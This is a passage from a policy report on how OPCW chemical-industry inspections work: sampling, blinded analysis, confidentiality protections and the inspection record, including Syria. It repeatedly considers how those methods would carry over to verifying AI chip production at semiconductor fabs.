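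Before leaving, the team leader may give a spoken opinion on the grade, but not a written one. The Secretariat decides the grade while preparing the final report. The Director-General then asks the government to explain any uncertainty, and informs the Executive Council if doubts remain or the facts suggest a violation.

### Taking samples

Sampling is potentially the strongest tool inspectors have, because it depends much less on the company's honesty than records and interviews do. Part VII states that inspectors "shall" sample and analyse at Schedule 2 sites to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They "may" do so at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

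The United States and the Secretariat disagreed about how much that "shall" required, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). American officials objected after inspectors took a sample at a Schedule 2 plant in the United States in November 2007. They wanted each team to explain why its site called for sampling and to consider less intrusive methods first. The Secretariat replied that the treaty obliged it to use sampling in all Schedule 2 inspections and that it needed no further reason.

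The Secretariat had the better reading of the text, but its practice has been closer to what the Americans wanted. Sampling at Schedule 2 sites began in earnest with an 18-month trial, which the OPCW reviewed in its *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-up Period* (2008). *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) reported that inspectors had completed 68 sampling missions at these sites by July 2014. For 2025 the OPCW planned only six sampling missions among 200 industry inspections, or 3 per cent, and its Director-General said in November that inspectors had completed all six.

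Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors and government officials watch. The staff might fill a bottle from a storage tank or a waste pipe, or wipe the inside of a reactor. A wipe may pick up traces of something the reactor made before its current product. The usual sample is 5 millilitres of an organic liquid or 250 millilitres of water.

The inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. They give one to the government, use two for tests on site and keep five in case another laboratory needs to test them, according to *Sampling and Analysis*, a paper from the OPCW's laboratory. The government can use its portion to repeat the test if it disputes the result.

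### How the machine identifies a chemical

Inspectors analyse samples mainly with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. They first use a solvent to extract the chemicals of interest from the sample. The chromatograph heats and vaporises about a millionth of a litre of the extract, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, thin tube. Different compounds cling to the tube's lining more or less strongly, so they come out at different times.

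As each compound comes out, the mass spectrometer breaks its molecules into electrically charged fragments and measures their masses. The resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, works much like a fingerprint. A computer compares it with the reference spectra in the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which contained data on more than 5,000 chemicals in 2014. Chemists can also compare the compound's travel time through the tube with the recorded time for the suspected chemical. The machine can detect a compound at about one part per million, or about four drops of ink in a 200-litre barrel.

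In "open" mode, the inspectors see the spectrum of every compound the machine detects. The company may not want this, since a sample could reveal a catalyst, an impurity that gives away the production method or a product not yet on the market. In "blinded" mode, the inspectors see only the compounds that match a relevant chemical in the OPCW's library. If nothing matches, they learn almost nothing about the sample except that the test found none of the listed chemicals.

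### False alarms and blind spots

By October 2008, inspectors had taken samples on 18 Schedule 2 inspections, according to the Secretariat's answers in the American cable. On ten of these inspections, the machine reported a scheduled chemical that was not there. Chemists ruled out the false match in eight cases by examining the spectrum or the travel time more closely. In the other two, the government agreed to let the team consult a large commercial library of spectra. One further mission found an undeclared scheduled chemical.

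Blinded mode makes false alarms harder to resolve. A harmless compound can have a spectrum very like that of a scheduled chemical, and a library of relevant chemicals may not include the harmless one. In 2008, inspectors could search a commercial library only in open mode, so a compliant company might have had to reveal its secrets to clear up a false alarm. The Secretariat was developing a blinded mode that could search a commercial library and expected it to be ready in 2009. The OPCW laboratory's later paper still lists restricted analysis among the method's limitations, because it can prevent chemists from fully identifying a sample's contents.

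The machine can also miss chemicals, because it cannot match one that is not in the library, and some entries on the schedules cover families with far more than 5,000 possible members. In blinded mode, a new agent outside the schedules, as the novichoks were in 2018, could pass through without the inspectors seeing anything unusual. In open mode, a chemist would at least see an unexplained spectrum and could ask about it.

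Nerve agents also break down, and some of the resulting compounds are difficult to detect with this equipment unless chemists first convert them into another form, as the review *Analysis of Organophosphorus-Based Nerve Agent Degradation Products by Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry (GC-MS)* explains. Ricin is a protein too large to turn into a vapour, so it needs different tests. In 2015, the OPCW's advisers still listed ricin and saxitoxin as a gap in its abilities. The Secretariat has since run a trial in which 28 laboratories tested for biological toxins, and 23 had achieved the maximum score by March 2025.

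Practical difficulties are probably a large part of why there have been so few sampling missions. The equipment is bulky and slow to set up, and a mission usually needs two extra inspectors. The British guide calls for companies to provide about 20 square metres of laboratory space, with power that can stay on overnight. From these preparations, the company can also tell that sampling is likely before the team arrives. By 2015, some mass spectrometers on the market weighed less than 15 kilograms. The OPCW's advisers blamed slow progress in sampling and analysis more on governments' reluctance to accept and pay for new methods than on the science.

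If the result on site is unclear, the inspectors can send portions of the sample to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories. Part VII does not require the government's consent for this at Schedule 2 sites, but Parts VIII and IX require it at the sites they cover. Governments have been more restrictive than the text. Britain treats removing samples as a last resort that needs its agreement, and the United States bars them from leaving the country. In January 2015, eight of the 21 laboratories on the approved list were suspended because they had done badly in recent tests.

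### The same visit at a fab

Most of the procedure would work at a fab with few changes. A fab agreement could copy the notice, the signed mandate, the equipment check, the briefing and the inspection plan almost word for word. Part II requires inspectors to obey site rules that protect "controlled environments", which would cover the clean rooms where fabs process wafers. The three grades for open questions would also be useful, but negotiators would have to set them strictly. One box of 25 wafers could yield about 900 usable AI chips at the rate assumed earlier, so a missing box should count as more than a clerical error.

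The material balance should work better for wafers than for chemicals. Wafers in process at the start of a month, plus those started during it, must equal the wafers finished, scrapped and still in process at the end. The fab in the earlier example might begin with 90,000, start 30,000, finish 29,000, scrap 1,000 and end with 90,000. Wafers can be counted individually, and the factory's software tracks every box, so the balance doesn't depend on a flow meter that is wrong by 1 per cent. If 300 wafers were missing from the accounts, an accurate count would reveal it.

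A wafer balance would not catch 300 AI wafers that the fab had recorded as phone processors, because the totals would still agree. A tour would not help much either. At a chemical plant, inspectors can learn something from a reactor that does not suit the declared product, but a foundry makes both kinds of chip on the same machines.

A chemical plant may complete a batch in hours or days, so inspectors can sometimes watch a product go from raw materials to storage. A wafer, however, takes three months to go through a fab. Even if inspectors spent all 96 hours following one wafer, they would see less than 5 per cent of the process, or roughly 45 steps out of a thousand. They would have to rely on logs for the earlier steps and on the next inspection team for the later ones.

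The slow process helps inspectors because an undeclared wafer has to stay in the building until it is finished, while an undeclared batch of chemicals could be gone within a week. If inspectors visited for four days at a random time each year, they would have about a one in four chance of overlapping with any particular wafer. With four visits spread fairly evenly over the year, nearly every wafer would be in the fab during at least one. Inspectors would still need a way to tell which wafers didn't match the records.

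### What a blinded test for chips would have to do

A fab's equivalent of the blinded chemical test would have to give inspectors a reliable yes or no to a narrow question about a wafer they picked themselves. The question might be whether the wafer carries a chip that the agreement covers, or whether it carries the product that the fab declared.

Almost everything else would have to stay hidden. The layout of a chip belongs to the foundry's customer, and the dimensions and materials of its layers could reveal how the foundry makes it. The number of defects would show what share of the chips work, which competitors would want to know. If the declaration identified products only by a code, the test might have to hide even the customer's name from the inspectors.

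One library of chemical spectra can serve every plant in the world, because a chemical has the same spectrum wherever it is made. Chips have no such standard. A library of known AI chips would contain the industry's most valuable secrets, and it would miss a new design that a state had developed for an undeclared run. Inspectors could test for a general feature of AI chips without a library, but designers could try to disguise that feature, as they have altered chips to escape export controls.

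Comparing a wafer with an approved example of the declared product would also catch new designs. But someone would first have to confirm that the example was a phone processor. The fab would also need a new example every time a customer revised its chip, because otherwise an ordinary design change would look like cheating.

Negotiators would have to decide what happens after a suspicious result. The chemical trials produced false matches on more than half of the first 18 missions, and in two cases the inspectors needed to see more before they could dismiss the matches. A chip company would want to know in advance how much it might have to reveal to show that a match was false. It would be especially reluctant to let a laboratory take a chip apart layer by layer, since that could expose the whole design.

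Both sides would also have to trust the instrument. The OPCW keeps its equipment under seal to prevent tampering, and governments inspect it to check that it is what the OPCW claims. A chip tester would need stronger guarantees, because the foundry would fear that the device secretly stored images, and the inspectors would fear that the foundry had rigged it to approve everything.

The test would be far more useful if it worked on unfinished wafers. A fab builds the transistors first and the wiring that connects them later, so a wafer in its first weeks may not yet carry enough of the design to identify the chip. If the test worked only on finished wafers, inspectors would have to mark the ones they chose and come back for them up to three months later, or find a way to make sure nobody swapped them in the meantime.

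## Protecting confidential business information

Inspectors who read a company's batch sheets and sales ledgers learn things its competitors would like to know. Trade associations had backed wide inspections on the understanding that the treaty would protect business secrets. The negotiators covered this protection in a separate annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017) sets out the working procedures in nearly 70 pages.

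### Who can read a company's information

The Annex allows the OPCW to require only the minimum information it needs for its work, and inspectors may not record information they happen to notice that is unrelated to compliance. Information is confidential if the government that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks a leak could harm that government or the treaty. A company that wants a document marked as confidential has to go through its government.

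The Policy has three levels of secrecy:

| Level | Expected harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine letters, general reports on inspection results |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples, process flow diagrams, site plans, lists of customers and the amounts they buy |

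Governments choose the confidentiality level for the information they supply, including their declarations. If an inspector learns something sensitive that nobody has marked, the inspector must treat it as highly protected until the government decides otherwise.

A document's classification level determines how carefully staff must handle it. Staff may read it only if they need it for their work, whatever their rank. Access to highly protected papers requires written authorisation case by case, and each copy is numbered. The Secretariat records everyone who opens a confidential file. Where it can, it files information about plants under codes instead of names.

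Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave. The Annex also forbids former staff, with no end date, to disclose what they learned. Governments receive 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about their territory.

These rules do much less to keep a company's figures from other governments. Under the Annex, the OPCW must routinely give each member state all the others' declarations, whatever their level of secrecy, because governments want to judge for themselves whether the others are complying. A Schedule 2 site's yearly tonnage is therefore available to 192 foreign governments, some of which own chemical companies. These governments promise to guard it as carefully as their own comparable secrets. This helps to explain why industry fought to declare output in ranges, which would keep exact figures off the form.

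The OPCW respects a state's confidentiality marking even when the information is widely known. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted eight states that had declared chemical weapons, but named only seven. The eighth, which specialists widely believe to be South Korea, had asked the organisation to treat its name as highly protected. That state finished destroying its weapons years ago, but official documents still call it "a State Party".

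### What a company can do after a leak

A company that suspects a leak must ask its government to make the allegation. The Director-General must then investigate, but can close the case early if there is too little evidence. Otherwise the Director-General informs the Executive Council and may suspend the suspect or block their access to files. If the investigation takes more than three months, the government should receive a progress report.

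Under the OPCW Policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, even an accidental one that harms nobody. The Director-General can discipline current staff and withhold some financial benefits from former staff. In a serious case, the Director-General can also lift an inspector's legal immunity so that a national court can try the case.

None of this compensates the company for a breach of confidentiality. The Annex states that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff, and the Policy leaves compensation to member states.

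A government that disagrees with the Director-General's findings can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regional groups. They serve as individuals rather than representatives of their governments. According to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the members for 2025 to 2027 include citizens of China, Russia, Japan and the Netherlands, but no American.

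The Commission tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to follow. It can impose a binding settlement only between two states that agreed to this beforehand. A complaint about an inspector would normally be a dispute between a state and the OPCW, so the Commission could only give advice.

Congress gave American companies a stronger remedy. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a company can sue the United States if an OPCW inspector takes its secrets. The company must usually give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. In court, the company must present enough evidence to support its claim, and the government must then disprove it.

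The court must consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This is relevant because, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, the first sign of a theft is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product at a price that doesn't include research costs. These cases would still be hard to judge, because the competitor might have worked out the process independently or bought it from an employee.

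If the government loses, it can try to recover the money from the inspector's home country. The law also requires sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years and on any foreign government that knowingly helped for at least five, although the President can waive those on governments. Inspectors who deliberately leak secrets can lose the right to enter the United States, as can their spouses and young children.

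American companies had also feared that competitors would use freedom of information requests to obtain their declarations. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* generally exempts business secrets obtained under the Convention from such requests. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure is a crime in most circumstances, according to the CWC UK National Authority. But a conviction would not restore the affected company's lead over its rivals.

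### Protecting secrets during a visit

Confidential information is easier to protect at the plant than to recover once it has reached the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex therefore allows photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one site to be kept there under lock and key. The drawings used in the trial inspection at Alcolac were also locked up on site.

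A facility agreement settles many of these questions in advance. It specifies which areas and records inspectors may see, how they will take samples, what instruments they may use and where sensitive papers will stay. The company and its government can then argue about access before the inspection instead of during its 96 hours. The agreement also helps inspectors, because it makes it harder for a company to claim halfway through a visit that something else is confidential.

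During the visit, the company can use managed access to hide whatever is sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The CWC UK National Authority suggests covering equipment, logging off computers, removing papers and limiting the number of inspectors in a room. Under "random selective access", inspectors choose one building, filing cabinet or set of documents from many, and the company may edit the documents before showing them.

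American companies can also plan an inspection route that avoids sensitive areas, or "hide in place", which means leaving an object where it is and not drawing attention to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns companies that they have to identify their own secrets, because its officials will not treat information as confidential unless the company has pointed it out. This could be a problem for a small firm that has never listed its secrets.

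The OPCW Policy extends to dust, because residue on a boot or an air filter could reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors may have to change their clothes, leave personal belongings outside or clean their equipment again. As a last resort, they may have to leave equipment behind.

Governments can also reject proposed inspectors in advance, such as a chemist who once worked for a competitor or who comes from a hostile state. If a government rejects so many that the OPCW struggles to do its job, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council. The Annex doesn't let governments reject the office staff who later read the reports, but it does entitle them to notice of that access.

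### Withholding an ink recipe

The thiodiglycol company described earlier used 82 tonnes of the chemical in ink last year. Suppose its valuable secrets are the ink's other ingredients and the mixing temperature. The inspectors don't need to know either, but they do need evidence that the 82 tonnes went into ink. That evidence is on the batch sheets, which also contain the whole recipe.

The company made 410 batches with 200 kilograms of thiodiglycol in each. It offers to show any batch sheets the inspectors choose, with the other ingredients, temperatures and customers' names blacked out. The batch number, date and weight of thiodiglycol remain visible. The inspectors pick 20 sheets at random and compare them with the log of transfers from the storage tank and the warehouse's record of finished ink. They also follow the pipe from the tank to the mixing vessel, where a cloth covers the temperature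 display, and find no branches.

If the company had invented a tenth of the batches to hide the diversion of 8.2 tonnes, a random sample of 20 sheets would include at least one false sheet about 88 per cent of the time. If it had invented only four batches, to hide 800 kilograms, the chance would be about 18 per cent. The inspectors would also have to recognise a false sheet, which is why they compare the sheets with records from other departments.

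Blacking out the recipe barely hinders the inspectors, since looking at more sheets would help them find a false batch but knowing the temperature would not. If they still had doubts, the company could offer an ink sample for blinded analysis, which could confirm that the ink contained thiodiglycol without revealing the other ingredients. If the company refused to show even the weights, the inspectors could not complete the material balance and would have grounds to record an uncertainty.

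### The record on leaks and disputes

The Confidentiality Commission had no disputes to resolve in its first nineteen years, up to May 2016, according to the OPCW (2016). No later case appears to have become public. The commission's members still meet every year, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) describes plans for a mock case to practise conciliation and arbitration.

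The commission has never been used, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has leaked anything, because its rulings are not binding and a government may see little point in asking for one. Still, a serious theft from a large chemical company would probably have led to a lawsuit or a public complaint by now, particularly in the United States, where the law allows such lawsuits.

The OPCW's best-known breach occurred outside its industry inspections. In 2019, internal documents leaked from its investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria. The Director-General ordered an inquiry, which concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had failed to protect confidential information. The two men disputed the organisation's findings about Douma, so their motives were very different from those of someone selling trade secrets. But the case showed that secrecy agreements and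 access records may not stop an insider who has decided to disclose information.

Governments can also leak information. The American diplomatic cable about the early sampling missions leaked from US files, not the OPCW's.

Foreign intelligence services have tried to break into the OPCW's networks. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of a car. The Netherlands expelled them, then made the operation public in October. Russia denied the accusation. The officers were probably more interested in the Salisbury poisoning and Syria than in trade secrets, and no theft of industry data seems to have come to light.

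The following month, member states set up a special fund for cybersecurity and physical security. The OPCW (2025) budget decision added about €1.75 million to the fund for 2026, partly to complete improvements to the headquarters needed after demonstrators forced their way inside in December 2021.

The risks of inspection should be compared with the ordinary risk of industrial espionage. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a 1992 survey in which eight of 11 American chemical companies reported attempts to take their secrets, with 21 incidents in total. Current or former employees took part in 37 per cent of the incidents, and foreign companies or governments in 35 per cent. The sample was tiny, and companies that had suffered a theft were probably more likely to reply. Even so, these companies already faced espionage before international inspections began.

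Chemical companies now seem to say little in public about the burden of inspections, but the time involved gives a rough idea of it. Based on OPCW totals, an average visit in 2024 took about 18 inspector-days at a Schedule 2 site and eight at an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). Company staff also have to prepare, guide inspectors and find records. The CWC UK National Authority reports that Britain receives about ten inspections a year and that most pass without incident, although this is the view of the officials who run them rather than the companies.

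### Secrecy as cover for a violation

A government that was cheating could use every one of these protections. It could put a cloth over an extra reactor, black out the incriminating line on a batch sheet, and call both trade secrets. The OPCW Policy forbids governments to use secrecy to conceal a violation, but inspectors cannot check for violations in equipment or records they are not allowed to see.

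The Convention makes each state responsible for showing that it complies. Under the Annex, a government may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect secrets, provided that it still meets this obligation. If a company will not uncover a reactor, it can offer maintenance records, a view of the pipes going in and out, or a sample. The government cannot veto what the inspectors write. If they still consider a fact relevant after full consultation, they can include it in their preliminary findings.

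The CWC UK National Authority advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use will arouse suspicion and lead to more questions.

This is a good answer when the secret and the evidence are separate, as they were on the ink company's batch sheets. It is less convincing when one item is both, or when the substitute evidence comes from the people who hung the cloth. It also assumes that a bad finding would embarrass the government. A state with a real weapons programme might prefer an uncertainty, which its diplomats could dispute for years, to the discovery of a nerve agent.

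Other governments cannot easily judge whether the substitute evidence was good enough. The Annex entitles them to routinely receive declarations and general reports on results, but not individual inspection reports, so they largely have to trust the Secretariat's judgement.

### What a visitor could learn at a fab

A trained engineer can learn a lot by walking through a chemical plant. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the likely sources of information: labels that show suppliers and ingredient purity, instrument panels that show temperatures and pressures, the pipe layout, and residues in valves. Smaller firms that depend on one unusual process have the most to lose.

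A walk through a fab would probably reveal less than a walk through a chemical plant. The wafers stay out of sight, and many of the machines are standard models that competitors also buy. An inspector could count the machines to estimate the fab's capacity, or notice an unusual ratio of one type to another. But most of the valuable knowledge is in the settings for a thousand manufacturing steps, which are stored on the fab's computers.

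Among a fab's records, a complete recipe for an advanced process could save a competitor years of work, and data on defects would help a rival estimate what each chip costs to make. The Office of Technology Assessment put the average investment behind each new drug of the 1980s at about $194 million, while TSMC spends more than $6 billion a year on research and development.

A foundry's production schedule also shows its customers' plans, which they guard along with their designs. Because production takes months, someone who saw that Nvidia had halved its orders would know well before investors did, and could profit from this without understanding chip-making. Some customers also supply armed forces, whose governments would have their own objections to foreign inspectors.

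Chemical companies also worried about inspectors from rival countries, but the chemical industry has thousands of firms, and many of its processes are old and widely known. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete to make the most advanced chips, and China is trying to catch up with them despite export controls. TSMC twice sued China's SMIC over stolen trade secrets. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005, and another $200 million plus some of its own shares in 2009.

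Trade secrets would still be easier to steal through employees than through inspectors. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people who had worked for TSMC with stealing details of its 2-nanometre process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. Inspections would add to a risk that foundries already face, but a foundry could not choose or dismiss inspectors as it can its engineers.

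### Which protections would work at a fab

A fab agreement could adopt much of the Confidentiality Annex unchanged. Its limit on what inspectors may ask for, three levels of secrecy, access records and numbered copies would all suit wafer data. Planned routes and covered screens would work too. Clean-room visitors must already wear special suits, so a rule about inspectors' clothing would add little burden.

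Blacking out documents would be harder at a fab. The ink company could hide its recipe because the inspectors needed only a weight. To verify what a wafer carries, inspectors may need to see the mask or the process recipe, which are the secrets that the foundry and its customers most want to protect.

Applied to chip fabs, the Convention's rule on sharing declarations would disclose far too much, giving every member government a monthly list of each foundry's products, wafer counts and customers. A fab agreement should probably send these details only to the inspectorate, and give governments national totals and a statement of whether the accounts balanced. Governments would then have less evidence of their own, so they would need to trust the inspectorate more than the OPCW's members need to trust theirs.

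Even the inspectorate should avoid storing all this in one building. The Russian operation in The Hague suggests that it would be an attractive target. The detailed records could stay locked up at the fab, as they do at a chemical plant. The inspectorate could keep only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. At the next visit, inspectors could use the fingerprints to confirm that the fab had not changed its records, though not that the records were originally accurate.

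The right to reject inspectors would help, but it could leave too few. If the United States and Taiwan refused all Chinese inspectors, and China refused all American and Taiwanese ones, many of the remaining experts would come from Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany, which have the necessary skills because they have their own chip industries. Some would have worked for the fab's competitors or suppliers, and might want to return. An engineer bound by a five-year secrecy agreement would still remember how TSMC solved a problem. The verification agreement would therefore also need a waiting period before former inspectors could work for a chip company, and salaries high enough for inspectors to accept it.

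The remedies for leaks would need the most change. If an inspector leaked an Nvidia design from a TSMC fab, the Convention's procedure would rely on the fab's government to complain, even though a company in another country would bear much of the loss. Taiwan could not complain if only member states were allowed to. Foundries and their customers should be able to bring claims themselves, before a panel whose decisions are binding.

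An inspectorate the size of the OPCW could not use its own funds to compensate a company for a serious loss. The OPCW's entire budget for 2026 is about €83 million, less than half of the cash SMIC paid TSMC in their 2009 trade-secret settlement. Member governments would have to guarantee the compensation, and those with the largest chip industries would probably insist that rival countries contribute.

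## What the inspections have found and missed

The OPCW carried out 241 Article VI inspections in each of the five years before the pandemic. Travel restrictions cut the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it has not yet returned to 241.

| Year | Article VI inspections | Inspections with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
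| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |
| 2025 | 200 | 6 |
| 2026 | 210 approved | – |
| 2027 | 241 approved | – |

The figures up to 2024 come from the OPCW's report for that year. The Secretariat carried out 2,123 inspections from 2015 to 2025. The programme started small in 1997 and grew gradually, so the total since then is probably about 5,000. If the Secretariat had kept to 241 inspections a year after 2019, it would have done 528 more by the end of 2025, which is more than two years' work at that rate.

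In November 2025, the Conference of the States Parties approved the numbers of inspections for 2026 and 2027. At the same meeting, India (2025) argued that 241 inspections would restore the earlier level and should not count as an increase. It suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds for the extra inspections ran short.

The shortage turned out to be much larger than that. When the Conference met again on 23 November 2026, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that she had ordered every unit of the Secretariat to suspend operations from 1 December and revise its plans for 2027. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (РИА Новости) quoted her in *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). The return to 241 inspections in 2027 is now doubtful.

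### What inspectors recorded in 2024

In 2024, governments declared 5,072 sites that were open to routine inspection, and inspectors visited 200 of them.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years needed to visit every site once at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

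According to the OPCW, none of the 200 inspections ended in an "uncertainty", the grade for visits where inspectors could not do their job. Eleven led to an "issue requiring further attention", such as an undeclared plant. In 108 inspections, the team recommended adding information to the declaration. Three more visits were largely wasted because mistakes in the declarations sent inspectors to OCPFs that were not open to inspection.

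More than half of the visits found something to correct. This suggests that inspectors check declarations carefully against what they see. It is much weaker evidence that they could find hidden production, because a company that miscounts its plants isn't trying to hide them.

Checks on trade figures also turn up many discrepancies. For 2023, governments reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the exporter's and importer's figures did not match for 567 (70 per cent). Most of these are surely innocent, but a real diversion would be hard to spot among so many.

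The inspection record contains very little laboratory evidence. Inspectors took samples on 61 of the 2,123 inspections between 2015 and 2025, or about 3 per cent.

No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. Inspection reports are confidential, so a small or disputed case could have remained secret. A clear case would probably have become public, because the Director-General would have had to inform the 41 governments on the Executive Council.

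### Deterrence, or looking in the wrong place

Supporters of the system can read this record as a success. A government that wants to make a nerve agent might like to use a pesticide plant that already has the equipment, but inspectors could arrive with five days' notice and any of hundreds of employees might notice something odd. If that risk deters the government, inspectors will find no weapons programme at its commercial plants, even though the inspections are working.

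That risk depends heavily on the type of plant. At the 2024 rate, an average OCPF had about a 3 per cent chance of being inspected in a year, or 14 per cent over five years. If inspectors noticed a hidden programme on half of their visits, which is only a guess, the chance of discovery at an average OCPF over five years would be about 7 per cent. An average Schedule 2 site had an 18 per cent chance of being inspected in a year, or about 64 per cent over five years. The odds at a particular plant can be quite different because the Secretariat weights its selection. Even a 7 per cent chance of discovery might deter a government that feared war or heavy sanctions, but it might not deter one already under sanctions.

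Sceptics can reply that inspectors find no weapons because they visit only sites that governments declare, and a government that means to cheat can leave the relevant building out. A few tonnes of nerve agent would be a serious military threat, and a small workshop on an army base could make that much without appearing in an industrial declaration.

A clean record would be expected under either account, so it can't show which is right. Nor can it rule out violations at declared plants. Suppose again that inspectors would notice a hidden programme half the time, and that one declared site in 350, or about 14 worldwide, had one. The probability that 2,123 visits to randomly chosen sites would miss all of them is about 5 per cent, so somewhat fewer than 14 hidden programmes could easily have gone undetected. The calculation is rough, because inspectors visit some sites repeatedly and do not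 choose purely at random. A single site could arm a country, and no feasible number of clean visits could show that no site has a hidden programme.

The two accounts could also both be right. Inspections might push weapons work out of commercial industry and onto secret military sites, where inspectors will not see it. That would still be useful, because a secret site needs its own equipment, chemicals and staff. These cost money and take time to assemble, and foreign intelligence services may notice the purchases.

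The pandemic could help separate these possibilities, because inspections fell by two-thirds for two years. If the visits had been keeping companies honest, inspectors should have found more serious problems when they returned than they had found before 2020. But this comparison would mostly measure carelessness, since no government would start a weapons programme because of a gap in inspections that might end at any moment.

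The random selection of plants for inspection allows a better test. Among OCPFs (other chemical production facilities) with similar odds of selection, chance decides which ones inspectors visit. The Secretariat could therefore compare the later declarations of visited plants with those of plants that were not selected. If the visited plants made fewer mistakes, inspections would be changing how companies behave, but that would be far from proof that they deter weapons programmes.

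Governments could also test detection directly, with mock inspections like the one at Luling. They could hide a harmless chemical at a working plant, with false records to match, and see whether an ordinary inspection team found it. Twenty such trials would give a measured detection rate to replace the guess of one in two. The companies and the Secretariat would have to agree, and the Secretariat might not welcome the result.

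The most direct evidence on deterrence would come from the people who planned a weapons programme, or from their files. The planners would know whether anyone had proposed using a commercial plant and why they rejected the idea. Such files rarely become available while the government is still in power.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared a stockpile, and by the following year the OPCW had verified its destruction. President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless continued to use chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). In one case, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

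Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW suspected this early on. In April 2014 a Declaration Assessment Team began comparing the declaration with documents, samples and interviews. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. Under its questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a weapons production facility, four research and development sites, work on six more chemical agents and many munitions.

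The Syrian amendments are the closest thing on record to a successful exposure by inspectors, but routine industry inspections played no part in them. The team worked under special decisions of the Executive Council and could pursue the same question for ten years, whereas an industry inspector has at most four days at a declared plant.

However, the team could not force Syria to answer. The Council had also ordered inspections twice a year at two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the government body responsible for much of the weapons work. Inspectors were to have access to every room in every building, a much stronger right than they have at an industrial plant. By November 2024 they had completed 11 of the roughly 16 scheduled rounds. In November 2018 they detected a chemical from a Schedule 2 family that includes ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. Six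 years later, Syria had still not given them enough information to resolve the issue.

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let the OPCW in. In 2025 its experts visited 19 sites, only four of which the old government had declared, and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. They concluded that Assad's officials had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of the declaration, and that at least two more locations should have been declared. More than 100 places may have been connected to the programme, according to the OPCW statement of March 2026. Samples from one undeclared location contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents.

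Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said in November 2025 that Syria's former government had tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead the Secretariat. This is only partly fair. Syria never convinced the Secretariat, which had reported for years that the declaration was wrong, but the undeclared sites stayed hidden until the government fell. Chemical attacks also continued after the declared stockpile was gone.

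Syria's government was cooperating, but it could not keep all the evidence safe. In August 2025, specialists from the old chemical weapons programme told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the authorities to leave them where they were, and both sides postponed a visit because the area was dangerous. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, they found 14 large empty containers but no cylinders. Officials said the next day that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the team saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

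In July 2026, member states restored the voting rights they had taken from Syria in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Eight months earlier, Arias had told them that Syria had not yet completed the steps they originally required for restoring those rights. They cited the change in circumstances as their reason instead.

Libya also had chemical weapons that inspectors missed and a new government later disclosed. It joined the Convention in 2004 and declared its mustard gas, but kept back some filled artillery shells. The authorities that replaced Muammar Gaddafi declared the shells in 2011.

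The cases of Syria and Libya support the sceptics' claim that a cheating government hides its weapons at undeclared sites. But they are a poor test of whether inspections deter cheating, because both countries had built their programmes, with their own laboratories and stores, before they joined the convention. Neither had much reason to move the work into a commercial plant. The risk of inspections might matter more to a country starting from nothing.

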